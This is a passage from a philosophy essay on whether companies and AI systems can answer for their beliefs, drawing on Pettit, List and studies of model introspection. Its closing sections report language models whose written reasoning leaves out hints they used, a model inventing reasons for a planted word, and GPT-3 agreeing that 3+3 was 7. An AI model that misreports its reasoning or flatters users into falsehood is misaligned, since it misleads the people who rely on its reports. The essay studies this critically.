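A company deciding whether to withdraw contaminated food can meet all of these conditions. Pettit wrote them for actions, but the last two have obvious counterparts for belief. The company in the informant case is answerable for its belief if it can judge that the informant's record counts against him and can stop relying on him for that reason.

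One excuse Pettit considers is that a company might plead that it can't judge whether selling toxic food is wrong. He replies that to make this plea, the company would need the concepts of right and wrong, and therefore the ability it denies having. But having a concept doesn't guarantee the ability to apply it, since a person who knows what a forgery is may be unable to tell whether a particular painting is forged. A better reply is that a company that finds such questions difficult can hire people who are good at answering them.

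The company might instead admit that selling toxic food is wrong, but plead that it can't monitor its employees closely enough to prevent such sales. Pettit answers that if it can set up an inspection system, it already has the capacity to live up to its judgement, though it may need some time at first. This confuses having a capacity with being able to acquire it, because someone who could learn Norwegian can't yet speak it. If the company sold the food before it had any inspectors, it should answer first for not having hired them. That is closer to Hieronymi's view of the prize-committee member, who should have managed what she came to know.

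### Do only the members reflect?

When a company's directors notice that its views conflict, we would naturally say that the directors, rather than the company, are reflecting. Perhaps calling the company responsible is just a short way of calling its members responsible.

List replies by comparing a company's members to parts of a person's body. A woman's muscles and visual cortex contribute to what she does, but she is the one who acts, and this would be true even if some other agent took over the work of her cerebellum. The comparison helps to explain how a company's actions could be its own, but it is imperfect because a director, unlike a muscle, understands what the company is doing. We can therefore ask the director to explain herself as well. List and Pettit both accept this, and neither thinks that holding a company responsible excuses its members.

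A better reply comes from a well-known legal example that List also uses. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if he did what the other side alleges, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different one of these three questions and yes to the other two, so all three think he isn't liable. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so a court that votes on the questions and derives its verdict from the results will find him liable.

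Suppose the defendant asks, "Why do you think I'm liable?" Each judge could reject the question because she doesn't think he is liable, just as someone without pockets can reject a question about the money in them. She can answer for her own votes and for agreeing to decide the case this way. But if anyone thinks he is liable, the court does. Any judge can explain the court's reasons, and the defendant can challenge those reasons on appeal.

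This shows that a group can have a view to defend that none of its members shares, but the objection was about reflection. That objection is easier to answer because a company can divide up the work of checking. One committee might decide whether the sweetener is safe and another whether it will sell, while a clerk compares their findings with earlier decisions and sends back any that conflict. The clerk may not know why either committee decided as it did. If she notices a conflict but never mentions it, she has reflected but the company hasn't. Her thought becomes part of the company's self-assessment only when it enters the process that settles what the company thinks, much as Roelofs allows a single thought to belong both to Bettie and to the couple.

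The reply is limited because it still relies on people who can recognise a contradiction or bad evidence. If the company replaced them all with staff who stamped forms according to a rulebook, it might pass the same checks for a while, but nobody would know how to handle an objection that the rulebook didn't cover. A company can take criticism because its members can, so although it may be answerable for views they don't share, its example doesn't show that an agent could be responsible if nothing in it understood reasons.

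### What is the point of holding a company responsible?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had been extremely careless about safety, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List warns against arguing that somebody must have been responsible, and that the company therefore was. If a freak movement of pedestrians causes a crush in which nobody behaved badly, it doesn't follow that the crowd is to blame.

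He suggests making sure in advance that there is somebody to hold responsible. A powerful organisation would have to show, before it received its licence, that it had procedures for judging its own conduct and acting on those judgements. If the ferry company lacked such procedures, it should not have been allowed to carry passengers.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that attributing moral responsibility to corporations achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. Pettit thinks it does achieve something, because employees who take part in wrongdoing often have good excuses, such as ignorance or fear of losing their jobs. If we couldn't blame the company either, people could set up companies to do profitable harm with little risk to themselves. Perhaps fines and damages could prevent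 this without blame, but rational responsibility would be useful even then. A regulator can ask a company why it thinks its sweetener is safe without blaming it for anything, and she might not learn the company's reasons by asking each director what he or she personally believes.

List also denies that companies are conscious. He thinks consciousness probably requires dense feedback of the kind found in the human cortex, which organisations lack. He concludes that organisations have only the rights that it is useful for people to give them, but that they can still be responsible. If he is right, a machine's lack of feelings wouldn't by itself stop it from being responsible, and List sees no conceptual reason why a sophisticated future robot couldn't meet his conditions. Unlike an organisation, though, a machine has no members to understand reasons on its behalf.

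### Who answers for a machine's beliefs?

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) count a state as a belief, roughly, if an agent takes something to be true and tends to reason and act accordingly. They don't object to calling such states "belief-like" in machines. One of their examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one.

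We can criticise Borden's score as a poor estimate, but there is no point in asking COMPAS to defend it. Ma and Valton think that, for now, the people who design or deploy the system are generally responsible for such beliefs. But they speculate that future systems might be *more* responsible for their beliefs than we are for ours. People can sometimes excuse a bad belief by pointing out that they have limited memory and little time to think, or that they can't choose what to believe. A machine might have far more memory and speed, and be able to delete stored information at will.

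These points would matter only if the machine were already the kind of agent that needs excuses. A pocket calculator doesn't get tired or distracted, but that doesn't make it more responsible for its sums than an accountant is for hers. Ma and Valton partly allow for this, since they suspect that responsibility depends on the kind of agency a system has. Being able to delete information is also a doubtful advantage. Someone who could erase her memory of the informant's failures would have more control over her beliefs about him, but she would be using it to avoid the evidence.

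### Coping with changed limits

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test for accountability that doesn't require finding beliefs inside a machine. On this account, a system is accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and we can discover its commitments by changing its internal limits and seeing how it adjusts.

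A strategy is *resource-rational* if no other strategy available to a system with the same limits would do better at the same goal in the same environment. Suppose a chess program can look only five moves ahead and uses the best method for programs with that limit. If we enable it to look fifty moves ahead, a different method may be better, in which case the program remains resource-rational only if it switches. *Meta-reflection* is the capacity to remain resource-rational when one's limits change. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity for that goal.

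Commitments can be stronger or weaker, depending on which limits defeat them. A vegan who eats meat only if she is starving has a stronger commitment than one who eats it if she is starving or if refusing would offend her host, because everything that defeats the first commitment also defeats the second, but not the other way round. If one vegan made an exception only for starvation and the other only for politeness, the account wouldn't rank their commitments.

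How we should respond to a failure depends on the limit that caused it. Fleig-Goldstein describes a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If a car overtaking him dangerously took up all his attention, he has an excuse. If he was upset about work, he deserves a ticket but can keep his licence. If he was drunk, and is caught drunk twice more, he is no longer competent to drive. The main consideration is whether the agent can reasonably be expected to improve. Since machines have different limits from ours, we would have to decide again which of their failures to excuse.

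Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments in some language models. If a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 would often agree, but GPT-4 kept to the right answer. By contrast, some image generators included an elephant when users asked for a room without one, and when users complained, they apologised but produced another image with an elephant.

Despite its name, meta-reflection doesn't require a system to judge its own reasons. Fleig-Goldstein even accepts that a stream that finds a new way downhill when something blocks its path might have a very weak commitment, though not one that makes it responsible. But it is hard to see how a stronger commitment of this kind would make the stream responsible, since even a stream that got round every obstacle would be unable to give reasons for the route it took.

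The account is more convincing about correction. Pointing out a mistake gives a system new information, and a system that keeps making the mistake shows that it can't use that information. By this standard Martin, who accepts every criticism and then hires another old schoolmate, isn't competent to choose between applicants. Fleig-Goldstein admits that the account doesn't allow for an agent who is fully competent but can't be corrected, and would treat such a person as incompetent rather than irredeemably blameworthy.

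### What a language model can tell us about itself

Fleig-Goldstein gives little weight to a machine's own account of its commitments, since a robot might claim to follow Asimov's laws and still intend to harm people. But Malmgren thinks that responsible agents must be able to tell, with moderate reliability, what they believe and why. If she is right, it matters for a model's responsibility whether its reports about itself draw on what is happening inside it.

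In "Looking Inward" (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter of a word they would give. They also trained other models to predict those features, using the same facts about the original models' behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama seemed to have information about itself that an observer lacked, though the method didn't work on more complex tasks.

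In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), Jack Lindsey intervened more directly. He identified the internal activity that corresponded to a particular concept, added it to a model while it was processing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and hardly ever reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also added the matching concept to its earlier activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

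Models have done worse at reporting how they reach their answers. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

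Newer models have replaced all of these and may give different results. Poor results wouldn't show that a model can't be responsible, because people misreport their reasons too. The man who explained that he liked earrings was still answerable for his choices. Good results wouldn't show that a model is responsible either, because noticing that someone has planted a concept is different from judging whether a belief is well supported. A model might notice every planted concept without ever correcting an answer.

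We would learn more from how a model responds to good and bad objections. Suppose a model concludes that the food is in the left box because the informant pointed there. It should withdraw this conclusion if we tell it about his poor record, but not if we tell it that he is wearing a green hat. A model that withdraws it in both cases is merely agreeing with whatever it is told, as GPT-3 did about its sum. If it withdraws the conclusion only when told about the record, and responds this way in many such cases, it is using criticism much as Peacocke's husband did when he remembered the faulty brakes, even if it can't describe its own workings.

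It also matters whether the correction lasts. When the company learns about the informant's record, someone can put it in the minutes for next year's directors to read. If a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, it will trust the informant again tomorrow, and we will have to complain to the people who can change it.
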